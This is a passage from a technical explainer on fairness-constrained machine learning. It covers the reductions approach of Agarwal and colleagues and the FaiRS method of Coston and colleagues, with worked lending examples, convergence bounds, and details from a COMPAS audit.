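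Agarwal and colleagues write the same thing with two costs per person, $C_i^0$ for predicting 0 and $C_i^1$ for predicting 1. Under statistical parity (they call it demographic parity), the costs in the two methods are:

| | Cost of predicting 0, $C_i^0$ | Cost of predicting 1, $C_i^1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 method | $\mathbf{1}\{Y_i=1\}$ | $\mathbf{1}\{Y_i=0\}+\dfrac{\lambda_{A_i}}{p_{A_i}}-\sum_a\lambda_a$ |
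| FaiRS, protected group | $\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{Y_i=1\}$ | $\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{Y_i=0\}+\dfrac{1}{p_1}$ |
| FaiRS, everyone else | $\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{Y_i=1\}$ | $\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{Y_i=0\}-\dfrac{1}{p_0}$ |

In the first row, $\lambda_a$ is the multiplier on the constraint that keeps group $a$'s average from being too high, minus the multiplier on the constraint that keeps it from being too low, so it can have either sign. The sum at the end appears because the 2018 constraints compare each group with the overall average, which depends on everyone. If there are two groups of equal size and the two methods train the same model, their multipliers satisfy $\lambda_1-\lambda_0=2/\lambda$.

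### From costs to labels and weights

Finding the rule with the lowest total cost is known as cost-sensitive classification. To turn it into ordinary weighted classification, give each person a training label and a weight:

$$\text{label}_i=\mathbf{1}\{C_i^0\ge C_i^1\},\qquad W_i=|C_i^0-C_i^1|.$$

The label is the cheaper prediction, and the weight is the amount lost by making the other one. Whatever the rule does, person $i$'s cost is

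$$\min(C_i^0,C_i^1)+W_i\,\mathbf{1}\{h(X_i)\ne\text{label}_i\}.$$

The first part is fixed, so the rule with the lowest weighted error on the new labels is also the rule with the lowest total cost. When the surcharge or discount outweighs $\lambda$, the new label can contradict the person's true outcome, and the learner then trains on that wrong label.

According to Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, the user guide to a Python library that implements the 2018 method, a base learner only has to fit a model, make predictions and accept a weight for each example. Fairlearn uses the formulas for $C_i^0$ and $C_i^1$ to compute a signed weight for each example. The sign determines the example's label, and the absolute value is the weight passed to the learner. If a learner uses a different name for its weight argument, the user can specify that name. Training requires the protected attribute to compute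 the costs, but the finished model requires it only if the developer also included it as a feature.

The same conversion is useful outside fairness. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) takes each example's label from the sign of its cost difference and its weight from the size. It also tries two ways of changing the training data instead of the weights. One resamples a data set of the same size, picking examples with probability proportional to their cost, which would suit a learner that cannot use weights. The other keeps only the highest-cost 30, 50 or 70 per cent of each class. Resampling preserves the weighted objective on average, but discarding the lower-cost examples changes it.

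When there are more than two classes, each example needs a cost for every class. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) builds that cost from an error term of $+1$ or $-1$ and the example's contribution to each fairness constraint, weighted by that constraint's current multiplier.

### Ten applicants, worked in full

Suppose a lender has data on ten past borrowers, five from the protected group (group 1) and five others (group 0). Three borrowers in group 1 and one in group 0 defaulted. A prediction of 1 means "will default". The ten borrowers' records are all different, and the class of models can express any rule, so the learner can choose each prediction freely. The lender wants the smallest statistical parity disparity with an error rate of at most 0.05.

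Each group is half of the data, so predicting 1 has a penalty of 2 for a person in group 1 and −2 for a person in group 0. The algorithm adds $\lambda$ to this penalty if the person repaid and subtracts $\lambda$ if the person defaulted. The table gives the resulting labels and weights at two values of the multiplier $\lambda$ from the run below.

| Borrowers | Number | Cost of predicting 1 | At $\lambda=5$ | At $\lambda=1.19$ |
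|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, defaulted | 3 | $2-\lambda$ | label 1, weight 3 | label 0, weight 0.81 |
| Group 1, repaid | 2 | $2+\lambda$ | label 0, weight 7 | label 0, weight 3.19 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 1 | $-2-\lambda$ | label 1, weight 7 | label 1, weight 3.19 |
| Group 0, repaid | 4 | $-2+\lambda$ | label 0, weight 3 | label 1, weight 0.81 |

Three of the ten people never change predicted label, because for them the accurate prediction also reduces the disparity. The other seven switch at $\lambda=2$. Above that value, the best response is the accurate rule, which predicts default for exactly the four defaulters. Its error is 0 and its disparity is $3/5-1/5=0.4$. Below 2, the best response predicts default for everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. It gets those seven people wrong, for an error of 0.7, and its disparity is $0-1=-1$.

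No single rule within the tolerance does better than 0.4. With ten people, error comes in steps of 0.1, so a limit of 0.05 allows no mistakes at all. A mixture can do better, though not without limit. One mistake adds 0.1 to the error and takes at most 0.2 off the disparity, so every rule and every mixture satisfies

$$\text{disparity}\ \ge\ 0.4-2\times\text{error}.$$

At an error of 0.05, the lowest possible disparity is therefore 0.3.

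We now run the game with $B=10$, $\eta=20$ and $\theta_1=0$. The accurate rule is 0.05 under the tolerance, so each round that trains it lowers the score $\theta$ by $20\times0.05=1$. The extreme rule is 0.65 over the tolerance, so each round that trains it raises $\theta$ by $20\times0.65=13$. The multiplier is above 2 as long as $\theta$ is above $\ln(1/4)\approx-1.39$.

| Round | $\theta$ | $\lambda$ | Rule trained | Average error so far | Average disparity so far |
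|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 | accurate | 0 | 0.400 |
| 2 | −1 | 2.69 | accurate | 0 | 0.400 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.19 | extreme | 0.233 | −0.067 |
| 4 | 11 | 10.00 | accurate | 0.175 | 0.050 |
| 14 | 1 | 7.31 | accurate | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| 16 | −1 | 2.69 | accurate | 0.044 | 0.313 |
| 17 | −2 | 1.19 | extreme | 0.082 | 0.235 |

After the jump in round 3, $\theta$ takes 13 rounds to come back down to −2, and the extreme rule returns in round 17. The run repeats this 14-round cycle, training the extreme rule once per cycle. After 14 rounds, the average has an error of $0.7/14=0.05$ and a disparity of $(13\times0.4-1)/14=0.3$, which is the best attainable. The average returns to exactly these values at every multiple of 14 rounds, and its swings in between get smaller.

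Despite this success, a run with $\nu=0.01$ would never pass the stopping test. The multiplier spends most of the cycle close to its ceiling of 10, so it averages 8.16 over a full cycle, far from the value of 2 at which the two rules tie. At 8.16, the accurate rule gives a Lagrangian of $0.4-8.16\times0.05=-0.008$, while the mixture gives 0.3, so the model player could apparently gain 0.308 by switching. The learning rate is too high. With $\eta=1$, the run opens with 28 accurate rounds and then settles into the same cycle of 14, but the multiplier stays between about 2.0 and 3.2 and averages 2.56. The gap then settles near 0.028. An even smaller rate would shrink it further but lengthen the opening.

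There is also more than one best mixture. Suppose the lender uses the accurate rule half the time and otherwise uses a second rule, which differs only in predicting that one defaulter in group 1 will repay. That mixture also has an error of 0.05 and a disparity of 0.3. It gives one person a wrong prediction half the time, whereas the algorithm's mixture gives each of seven people a wrong prediction one time in 14. The algorithm never trains the second rule in this example because that rule is a best response only when the multiplier is exactly 2. The two mixtures have the same Lagrangian value, but the people affected might care which one is used, and some would object to any random choice between predictions.

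### When the learner cannot fit every label

Since the ten files were all different, only the labels mattered in that example. Weights start to matter when the learner has to give several people the same prediction. Suppose three borrowers in group 1 had identical files, and two defaulted while one repaid. The most accurate prediction for that file is default. But at $\lambda=5$, the two defaulters have label 1 with a combined weight of 6, and the borrower who repaid has label 0 with a weight of 7, so the learner predicts repayment for all three.

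The general pattern is easiest to see in the standard form of the problem. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) defines the cost-sensitive risk of a classifier as

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}(\text{predict }0,\ Y=1)+\alpha\,\mathbb{P}(\text{predict }1,\ Y=0),$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative price of the two kinds of mistake and $\alpha=0.5$ gives ordinary error. The classifier that minimises this risk predicts 1 when the probability of the outcome is above $\alpha$. At $\lambda=5$, wrongly predicting default costs 7 in group 1 and missing a default costs 3, so $\alpha=0.7$. In group 0 the costs are the other way round and $\alpha=0.3$. With groups of equal size, the best response therefore predicts default above a risk of $\tfrac12+1/\lambda$ in group 1 and above $\tfrac12-1/\lambda$ in group 0. As $\lambda$ falls towards 2, the two cut-offs move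 out to 1 and 0, and below 2 they leave the range of possible risks altogether, which produces the extreme rule.

Those cut-offs assume that the model can tell the groups apart. If it can't see group membership, the best it can do is use the chance $q$ that someone with those features belongs to group 1. Its cut-off is then

$$\tfrac12+\frac{2q-1}{\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=5$, the cut-off is 0.6 for a file that has a 0.75 probability of belonging to a group 1 member. Even if a model is trained without the protected attribute, its decisions still depend on how closely a person's file resembles those of the protected group.

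Most learners don't minimise weighted error directly, because it changes in jumps and is hard to optimise. They minimise a smoother substitute, such as logistic loss, and predict 1 when their output is at least 0.5. After reweighting, that output is no longer an estimate of risk. For the three identical files, a weighted logistic model that could fit them exactly would output $6/13\approx0.46$, although two of the three people defaulted. The output still works for a yes-or-no rule, but a lender that wants risk scores needs a different construction.

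### Risk scores as a stack of yes-or-no decisions

A score between 0 and 1 is harder to handle because there is no finite list of predictions to price. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal and colleagues get round this by cutting the score at a grid of thresholds, and Coston and colleagues use the same device. Choose $N$ thresholds, $z=1/N,\,2/N,\dots,1$, and for each one ask whether the score reaches it:

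$$h_f(x,z)=\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ge z\}.$$

With $N=10$, a score of 0.37 reaches three of the ten thresholds (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), so the average of its yes-or-no answers is 0.3, the score rounded down. Apart from rounding, then, the average answer across the grid equals the score, and the average of the disparities at each threshold equals the disparity in average scores. Coston and colleagues bound the rounding error in the disparity at $(|\beta_0|+|\beta_1|)/N$, which is 0.05 for statistical parity on a grid of 40. The real error is smaller because both groups' scores are rounded down, so the two errors partly cancel.

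The loss needs a similar decomposition. Each time a score passes another threshold, the loss changes a little, and the cost function $c(y,z)$ records the change, scaled up by $N$:

$$c(y,z)=N\left[l\!\left(y,\,z+\tfrac{1}{2N}\right)-l\!\left(y,\,z-\tfrac{1}{2N}\right)\right].$$

Adding up the changes for all the thresholds that a score reaches gives back its loss, since the intermediate terms cancel:

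$$l(y,f(x))\ \approx\ l\!\left(y,\tfrac{1}{2N}\right)+\frac1N\sum_{z}c(y,z)\,h_f(x,z).$$

For half the squared difference, $l(y,u)=(y-u)^2/2$, the cost is $c(y,z)=z-y$ at every threshold below 1. For a borrower who defaulted ($y=1$) and has a score of 0.37, the three thresholds below the score contribute $(-0.9-0.8-0.7)/10=-0.24$, the starting term is $0.95^2/2=0.451$, and the total is 0.211. The true loss is $0.63^2/2=0.198$. The two differ because the approximation replaces every score between 0.3 and 0.4 with the midpoint, 0.35.

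The factor of one half ensures that the loss never changes faster than the score, as the theory requires. This keeps $c(y,z)$ between −1 and 1. Logistic loss needs rescaling for the same reason. The starting term doesn't depend on the model, so it can be left out of training, but its average must be subtracted from the tolerance before comparing the tolerance with the summed costs.

Each person now has a cost at every threshold:

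$$C_{i,z}=s_i+\lambda\,c(Y_i,z).$$

The augmented data set has one row for each pair of person and threshold, $n\times N$ in all, with features $(X_i,z)$ and cost $C_{i,z}$. Each row's cost is converted to a label and a weight as before. The fairness term $s_i$ is the same in all of a person's rows, whereas in *Fair Regression*, which compares whole distributions, it varies with the threshold.

This construction has two practical drawbacks. One is that the classifier must come from a score. A decision tree that treated $z$ as just another feature could predict that someone reaches 0.6 but not 0.4, which is impossible for a score. Agarwal and colleagues say that learners for this structure may not be available off the shelf, but that gradient-based ones, such as logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks, are easy to adapt. The other drawback is the size of the training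 set. Ten thousand applicants and 40 thresholds make 400,000 rows, and the theory calls for a finer grid for larger samples, typically with $N$ growing as the square root of $n$, so a hundred times as many applicants means a thousand times as many rows.

### The least-squares shortcut

To avoid the large data set, *Fair Regression* goes back to one row per person. For each person, the algorithm adds up the costs across the thresholds and finds the score $U_i$ between 0 and 1 at which the total is lowest. It then fits an ordinary least-squares regression to these targets:

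$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(U_i-f(X_i)\bigr)^2.$$

The targets depend only on group and outcome, so with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, each round requires computing only four targets. On 1,000 records from a law school data set, Agarwal and colleagues found that one call to a cost-sensitive learner for linear models took 18.9 seconds, while least squares took 3.5 seconds for linear models and 3.6 seconds for tree ensembles. Coston and colleagues used the least-squares shortcut in their experiments, with losses in performance that varied by data set and disparity measure.

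Some algebra shows what the shortcut gets wrong. With half the squared difference as the loss, and ignoring the rounding, person $i$'s total cost for a score $u$ is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(u-Y_i)^2+s_i\,u\ =\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(u-\Bigl(Y_i-\frac{s_i}{\lambda}\Bigr)\right)^2+\text{constant}.$$

This is already a least-squares problem, with the outcome shifted by $s_i/\lambda$. For squared loss in FaiRS, the shortcut would therefore be exact if the targets could go outside the range from 0 to 1. But yes-or-no outcomes sit at the two ends of that range, so half of the shifts point outwards and are lost. With groups of equal size and $\lambda=20$, the shift is 0.1:

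| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, ideal target | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Group 1, target used | 0.9 | 0 |
| Group 0, ideal target | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Group 0, target used | 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose some applicants in each group have a true default risk of 0.30, and the model can score the two groups separately. The exact best response gives them scores of 0.20 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 0. The shortcut gives $0.3\times0.9=0.27$ in group 1 and $0.3\times1+0.7\times0.1=0.37$ in group 0, so the groups move apart by 0.10 instead of 0.20. The game can lower $\lambda$ to move them further apart, but that doesn't fully fix the problem. The exact solution shifts every score in a group by the same amount until it reaches 0 or 1, whereas the shortcut shrinks all the scores in group 1 in proportion, so it hardly moves the low ones. For squared loss, a user could leave the targets unclipped, as long as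 the learner keeps its own scores between 0 and 1.

When the loss isn't squared error, or the fairness term varies by threshold, the cost curve is no longer a parabola, and using least squares to fit its lowest point is only an approximation. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a version that keeps the original loss. For logistic loss, it enters each person twice, once with label 1 and weight $U_i$ and once with label 0 and weight $1-U_i$, which only doubles the size of the data set. A logistic model that could fit each person separately would then output the target.

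### A gap in losses needs no grid

Sometimes the concern is that a model predicts less accurately for one group than for another. The disparity is then a difference in average loss,

$$\text{disparity}(f)=\mathbb{E}[\,l(Y,f(X))\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[\,l(Y,f(X))\mid A=0].$$

The grid was necessary because the earlier disparities involve the score itself while the constraint involves its loss. Here both involve only the loss, so they combine into a single weighted average without any thresholds:

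$$L(f,\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\,l(Y_i,f(X_i))-\lambda\epsilon,\qquad W_i=\lambda+\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i=1\}}{p_1}-\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i=0\}}{p_0}.$$

Any learner that minimises a weighted loss can find the best response on the original $n$ rows with the original outcomes. (The supplement to Coston and colleagues' paper prints the weights with the two groups swapped, which would minimise the opposite gap.)

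$W_i$ is negative for group 0 whenever $\lambda$ is below $1/p_0$. With groups of equal size and $\lambda=1.2$, the weights are 3.2 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 0, so training rewards the model for predicting badly in group 0. This follows from the objective, since raising one group's loss closes the gap just as lowering the other's does. But standard learners require weights that are zero or more, and *Fair Regression* assumes such weights. For yes-or-no predictions, one can make a negative weight positive and reverse the label, because avoiding one answer is the same as choosing the other. This also works for the absolute difference between a score and a yes-or-no outcome. It fails for squared loss, where a negative weight turns the person's loss curve upside down and the total may no longer have a single lowest point.

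Bounded group loss, the constraint that *Fair Regression* uses, avoids negative weights. It requires every group's average loss to stay below a set level, and each person in group $a$ has a weight of $1+\lambda_a/p_a$, which is always positive. Because the limit applies to each group separately, predicting worse for the better-served group doesn't help a model meet it. Bounded group loss is also the only fairness constraint for regression in Fairlearn's guide.

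## What do the theorems guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Each round of the game requires two training runs, so more rounds mean more computing time. In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues proved limits on how many rounds their algorithm can need and how far its answer can be from the best one. Coston and colleagues extended both results to FaiRS. The theorems are most useful for showing how the errors shrink with more data and computing time. For a data set as small as the one in the COMPAS audit, the limits are too loose to certify a result.

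### The limit on the number of rounds

After $t$ rounds, the duality gap satisfies

$$\nu_t\ \le\ \frac{B\log(K+1)}{\eta t}+\eta\rho^2B,$$

where $K$ is the number of constraints (one in signed FaiRS, three in the absolute version) and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. $B$ is the cap on the multipliers, as before. $\rho$ is the largest amount by which any model in the class can miss a constraint's limit, in either direction. In signed FaiRS, that is the largest value of $|\text{loss}(h)-\epsilon|$.

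The gap is never larger than the multiplier player's regret, so the proof only has to bound the regret. Agarwal and colleagues take that bound from a 2012 survey by Shalev-Shwartz, but a short argument also gives it. Count the dummy option as well as the constraints, which makes $K+1$ options. Let $r_{t,k}$ be the amount by which model $h_t$ violates constraint $k$ (always 0 for the dummy), and let $p_{t,k}=\lambda_{t,k}/B$ be the share of the budget on option $k$. Let $S_t$ be the sum of $\exp(\theta_{t,k})$ over all the options, which starts at $K+1$. Since $e^x\le1+x+x^2$ for $x\le1$, a learning rate with $\eta\rho\le1$ gives

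$$\frac{S_{t+1}}{S_t}=\sum_k p_{t,k}\,e^{\eta r_{t,k}}\ \le\ 1+\eta\sum_k p_{t,k}r_{t,k}+\eta^2\rho^2\ \le\ \exp\Bigl(\eta\sum_k p_{t,k}r_{t,k}+\eta^2\rho^2\Bigr).$$

Multiplying these ratios over $T$ rounds gives an upper limit on $S_{T+1}$. But $S_{T+1}$ is also at least $\exp(\eta\sum_t r_{t,k})$ for each single option $k$. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{t} r_{t,k}\ \le\ \sum_t\sum_{k'}p_{t,k'}r_{t,k'}+\frac{\log(K+1)}{\eta}+\eta\rho^2T.$$

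The left side is the total reward from keeping the whole budget on option $k$, and the first term on the right is the reward the player actually got. Multiplying by $B/T$ turns the last two terms into the bound.

The two terms of the bound pull the learning rate in opposite directions. A low rate makes the first term slow to shrink, while a high rate leaves the second term large however long the algorithm runs. To guarantee a gap of $\nu$, give each term half of it. The second term equals $\nu/2$ when $\eta=\nu/(2\rho^2B)$. With that rate, the first term is $2\rho^2B^2\log(K+1)/(\nu t)$, which falls to $\nu/2$ once

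$$t\ \ge\ \frac{4\rho^2B^2\log(K+1)}{\nu^2}.$$

Halving $\nu$ or doubling $B$ therefore quadruples the limit. The number of constraints matters much less. Going from one multiplier, as in signed FaiRS, to 160, as in the *Fair Regression* experiments, multiplies the limit by about seven if nothing else changes.

The bound covers the worst case over all possible sequences of models, and it can be very pessimistic. In the example of the ten applicants, with $B=10$ and $\nu=0.01$, a rule that is wrong about everyone exceeds the tolerance by 0.95, so $\rho=0.95$. The theorem then requires a learning rate of about 0.00055 and allows up to 2.5 million rounds to find the right mix of two rules. At a learning rate of 1, the gap in that example settled near 0.028, while the second term of the bound alone is about 9 at that rate.

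### Where the remaining error comes from

Agarwal and colleagues identify three sources of error in the algorithm's answer: a finite sample, the cap $B$, and stopping at a gap of $\nu$ instead of zero. They say that the first is unavoidable but that more rounds can reduce the other two.

Stopping early mainly affects the quantity the algorithm minimises, and the cap mainly affects the constraint. In the 2018 method, the error rate on the training data is at most $2\nu$ above the best attainable, and each fairness constraint may be exceeded by $(1+2\nu)/B$. FaiRS instead minimises disparity and constrains the loss, so the disparity is within $2\nu$ of the best, while the loss may exceed its tolerance by $(|\beta_0|+|\beta_1|+2\nu)/B$, the threshold for returning null. The looser guarantee is therefore on the loss, which determines whether a model counts as good.

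When a model predicts scores, the grid of thresholds is a fourth source of error. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal and colleagues show that rounding to the grid changes the loss by at most $1/N$, or 0.025 on a grid of 40. Half of that limit covers rounding the outcome, which yes-or-no outcomes don't need, so their limit is 0.0125. An error of that size can still matter if the tolerance is only a few thousandths above the benchmark's loss.

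The finite sample is harder to account for, because the algorithm searches a large class and may pick models that perform well only on the training data. The proofs account for this using Rademacher complexity, $R_n$, which measures how closely the models in a class can match $n$ random coin flips. They assume that $R_n\le Cn^{-\phi}$ for some constant $C$ and some $\phi$ no greater than ½. According to Agarwal and colleagues, $\phi=\tfrac12$ for the vast majority of model classes, including linear models with bounded coefficients and any class of bounded VC dimension (the largest number of points its models can label in every possible way).

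The class in the ten-applicant example fails this assumption. It can express any rule, so for any set of coin flips it contains a rule that picks out exactly the heads and another that picks out exactly the tails. Its complexity is therefore at least ½ at every sample size, and the theorem gives no useful information about an eleventh applicant. Flexible learners can have a milder form of this problem. Agarwal and colleagues left out their results for tree ensembles on the smaller data sets, which had about 1,000 training records each, because the ensembles overfitted so heavily.

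For scores, the relevant complexity is that of the yes-or-no questions "does this score reach $z$?", which can be higher than the complexity of the scores themselves. For example, if all the scores in a class lie between 0.499 and 0.501, they can hardly match random numbers, but cutting them at 0.5 might reproduce any set of labels.

### The FaiRS guarantee

Coston and colleagues combine these errors in one theorem. Let the cap $B$ and the number of thresholds $N$ grow in proportion to $n^{\phi}$, and let $\nu$ shrink in proportion to $n^{-\phi}$. The algorithm then stops within $O(n^{4\phi})$ rounds. With high probability, it either returns null, in which case no mixture meets the tolerance, or returns a mixture $\hat Q$ with

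$$\text{loss}(\hat Q)\ \le\ \epsilon+\tilde O(n^{-\phi}),$$

$$\text{disparity}(\hat Q)\ \le\ \text{disparity}(Q)+\tilde O(n_0^{-\phi})+\tilde O(n_1^{-\phi})$$

for every mixture $Q$ that truly meets the tolerance. Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of people in the events $\mathcal{E}_0$ and $\mathcal{E}_1$, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. These are statements about the whole population, including people outside the training data. The version for missing outcomes needs further assumptions.

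$B$ and $\nu$ are set this way because there is little point in solving the training problem more exactly than the data justify. These settings also explain the exponent in the limit on the number of rounds, which depends on $B^2/\nu^2$ and so grows as $n^{2\phi}\times n^{2\phi}=n^{4\phi}$. In the usual case of $\phi=\tfrac12$, the limit grows with the square of the sample size, so ten times as many people raises it a hundredfold, and each round runs on a larger data set.

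The error in the disparity depends on the size of the groups being compared, which may be far smaller than the sample. Suppose a lender has data on 10,000 borrowers, 1,000 of them in the protected group, and 80 of those 1,000 defaulted. If the lender measures balance for the positive class, with default coded as 1, then $n_1$ is 80. At $\phi=\tfrac12$, the error for that group is on the order of $1/\sqrt{80}\approx0.11$, while the error in the loss is on the order of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$.

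The theorem guarantees that the mixture's loss is close to the limit, but not that the mixture belongs to the set of good models. The proof loosens the tolerance on the training data because the algorithm could otherwise exclude the best mixture if its loss there happened to be slightly above the limit. A lender that has to stay within the limit should tighten the training tolerance instead, but the guarantee comparing its mixture with the best one at the original tolerance then no longer applies.

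### The bounds in the COMPAS audit

In their audit of COMPAS, Coston and colleagues used data on $n=3{,}607$ people and set $B=\sqrt n/2\approx30$ and $\nu=1/\sqrt n\approx0.017$. With these settings, the limit on the number of rounds simplifies to

$$4\rho^2\cdot\frac n4\cdot n\,\log(K+1)=\rho^2n^2\log(K+1),$$

which is about 9 million times $\rho^2$ for signed disparity. If the loss is half the squared difference, it cannot exceed 0.5, so with a tolerance near 0.10 the value of $\rho$ is at most about 0.4 and the limit is about 1.4 million rounds. At 3.5 seconds per training run, the time that *Fair Regression* gives for one least-squares fit on 1,000 records, two runs per round would take nearly four months. Actual runs stop far earlier. For absolute disparity, $K=3$ and $\rho$ can be as high as 2, because a disparity of $-1$ is 2 below a ceiling of 1, and the limit rises to about 72 million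 rounds.

The permitted excess loss is a more serious problem. For statistical parity, $|\beta_0|+|\beta_1|=2$, so the formula gives an excess of $(2+0.033)/30\approx0.068$. The benchmark's loss is near 0.10, so a 5 per cent tolerance would allow an increase of only 0.005. The theorem therefore lets the returned model's loss exceed the limit by more than 13 times that allowance. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 has a half-squared loss of 0.125, well below the 0.173 that the theorem permits. Raising $B$ alone to about 2,000 would reduce the permitted excess to 0.001, but it would raise the limit on rounds to about 41 billion times $\rho^2$.

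The excess is much smaller if the cap is comfortably above the price that the problem needs. Let $\lambda^*$ be the multiplier at the exact saddle point. Exceeding the tolerance by an amount $e$ can reduce the disparity by at most $\lambda^*e$, but the multiplier player can charge $Be$ for it. At an approximate saddle point, the difference cannot be more than $2\nu$, so

$$e\ \le\ \frac{2\nu}{B-\lambda^*}.$$

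In the earlier example with three models, $\lambda^*$ was 18.9. With the COMPAS values of $B$ and $\nu$, this formula would limit the excess to 0.003. With a cap of 10, which is below $\lambda^*$, the formula gives no limit, and the algorithm returned a model that exceeded the tolerance. $\lambda^*$ is unknown before the run, but an average multiplier close to $B$ suggests that the cap may be too low.

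Checking the mixture's loss on the training data would catch such a violation, but it doesn't remove the sampling error. With the constants in the 2018 proof, the sample loss and the true loss of every model in the class differ by at most

$$2R_n+\frac{2}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

except with probability $\delta$ (here a chance of failure, not the tolerance). FaiRS needs such a statement for three averages, the loss and the two group means, so $\delta=1/60$ gives 95 per cent confidence overall. For 3,607 people the bound is then 0.059, even if $R_n$ is set to zero. It counts twice, because the proof loosens the tolerance by this amount and the true loss may exceed the sample loss by the same amount again. The total of 0.118 is larger than the benchmark's loss. Bringing it down to 0.005 would take about 2 million people.

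Testing the mixture on fresh data gives a much tighter bound on its true loss. The long formula must cover every model the algorithm might have chosen, but the bound for a single mixture fixed before the test needs only the last term. With 3,607 new people, the measured loss is within 0.023 of the true loss with 95 per cent confidence, and within about half that if the loss cannot exceed 0.5. An auditor should therefore rely on the measured duality gap, the loss on the training data and a held-out test, and use the theorem mainly as a guide to how $B$, $\nu$ and the number of thresholds should change with the sample size.

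### What the proofs need

| Requirement | Where the proof uses it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| An exact base learner | Each new model is the true best response | The limit on rounds, the $2\nu$ bound and the meaning of null |
| Disparity linear in the predictions | A mixture's disparity is the average of its models' disparities | The saddle point and the argument for averaging |
| Events that don't depend on the model | Group sizes stay fixed, so each person has a fixed cost | Linearity, and with it the reduction to weighted training |
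| Enough people in each event | Group averages in the sample are close to the true ones | The guarantee on disparity for new people |
| A class whose complexity shrinks with $n$ | Sample averages are accurate for all models at once | Both guarantees for new people |
| New people from the same population | The sample represents future cases | Both guarantees for new people |

The last three requirements are needed only for the guarantees about new people, so the results on the training data still hold if one of them fails. For example, a lender whose applicants change after a recession still has a near-optimal mixture for its old applicants.

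If an inexact learner always comes within $\kappa$ of the best response, the same proof holds with $\kappa$ added to the gap. But Agarwal and colleagues describe the least-squares shortcut as a heuristic and give no such $\kappa$ for it, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover Coston and colleagues' own experiments. With this shortcut, failing to find a model that meets the tolerance doesn't show that none exists, because a better learner might have found one.

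The minimum number of people required in each event is easy to meet, but getting enough people for a useful error bound is hard. One form of the 2018 guarantee requires an expected group size of at least $8\ln(2/\delta)$, which is about 38 people at $\delta=1/60$. This ensures only that the sample will probably contain at least half the expected number. For a group with an expected size of 40, the bound on the error in its average prediction is still about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1.

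### Which fairness measures qualify

The guarantees cover only definitions of fairness that meet the requirements on linearity and events. FaiRS covers fewer definitions than the 2018 method because it minimises a single weighted sum of two averages, while the 2018 method accepts any number of linear constraints.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | 2018 method | FaiRS |
|---|---|---|---|
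| Statistical parity | Average prediction | Yes | Yes |
| Balance for the positive or negative class | Average prediction among people with that outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds, or error-rate balance | Both of those balances at once | Yes | One balance at a time |
| Overall accuracy equality | Error rate | Yes | Yes, as a gap in losses |
| Predictive parity | Share of those predicted 1 whose outcome is 1 | No | No |
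| Calibration | Actual risk among people with the same score | No | No |

The argument for averaging the rounds does not hold for predictive parity, because its event, being predicted 1, depends on the model. As a result, a mixture's value need not be the average of its models' values. Suppose one model flags 10 people in a group as likely to reoffend and 8 of them do, a share of 0.80. Another flags 40, of whom 20 reoffend, a share of 0.50. Using each model half the time flags 25 people on average, of whom 14 reoffend, so the share is 0.56 rather than the midpoint, 0.65. The second model counts for more because it flags more people. The argument fails for calibration for the same reason.

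Ratios need more care. Agarwal and colleagues list treatment equality, which requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in each group, among the measures that their method covers, but they omit the details. That condition is linear only if someone fixes the common ratio in advance. The same trick works for the four-fifths rule. Minimising the ratio of two approval rates is outside the theory, but requiring the protected group's rate to be at least 0.8 times the other group's is the linear condition

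$$0.8\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid A=0]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid A=1]\ \le\ 0,$$

where a prediction of 1 means approval. The left side is a FaiRS disparity with $\beta_0=0.8$ and $\beta_1=-1$. With approval rates of 60 and 45 per cent, it equals 0.03, so the model fails the test. A lender could minimise this quantity with signed FaiRS and see whether it reaches zero within the loss tolerance.

The 2018 method can also impose several definitions of fairness at once, but some of them conflict. If no model or mixture of models in the class satisfies them all, there is no fair solution to compare the answer with, so the guarantee is vacuous.

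## How well does the method converge in practice?

In practice, the method stops after tens or hundreds of rounds, while the theorems allow millions. Some runs stop early because the software has shortcuts that find a near-optimal mixture quickly. Others reach a cap on the number of rounds or pass a stopping test they should have failed. The user can measure the final mixture's loss and disparity on the training data, but it is much harder to know whether the search missed a less disparate mixture.

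### Settings and run times

For the COMPAS audit, Coston and colleagues searched logistic regression models of a defendant's age and number of prior offences. For each of three measures of racial disparity, they looked for the lowest and highest values among models whose training loss was within 1 per cent of COMPAS's. They allowed at most 500 rounds, used a grid of 40 thresholds, and capped the multiplier at about 30 when minimising disparity and about 60 when maximising it. They ran everything on a 2012 MacBook Pro. COMPAS itself had a loss of 0.102 on the test data.

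| Measure | Minutes, lowest disparity | Minutes, highest disparity | Test loss, lowest disparity | Test loss, highest disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 7.3 | 24.1 | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| Balance for the positive class | 8.5 | 24.2 | 0.099 | 0.085 |
| Balance for the negative class | 22.2 | 23.6 | 0.094 | 0.073 |

Four of the six searches took between 22 and 25 minutes and probably reached, or came close to, the cap of 500 rounds. That would be about 2.9 seconds a round. At the same speed, the two shorter searches would have stopped after about 150 and 175 rounds.

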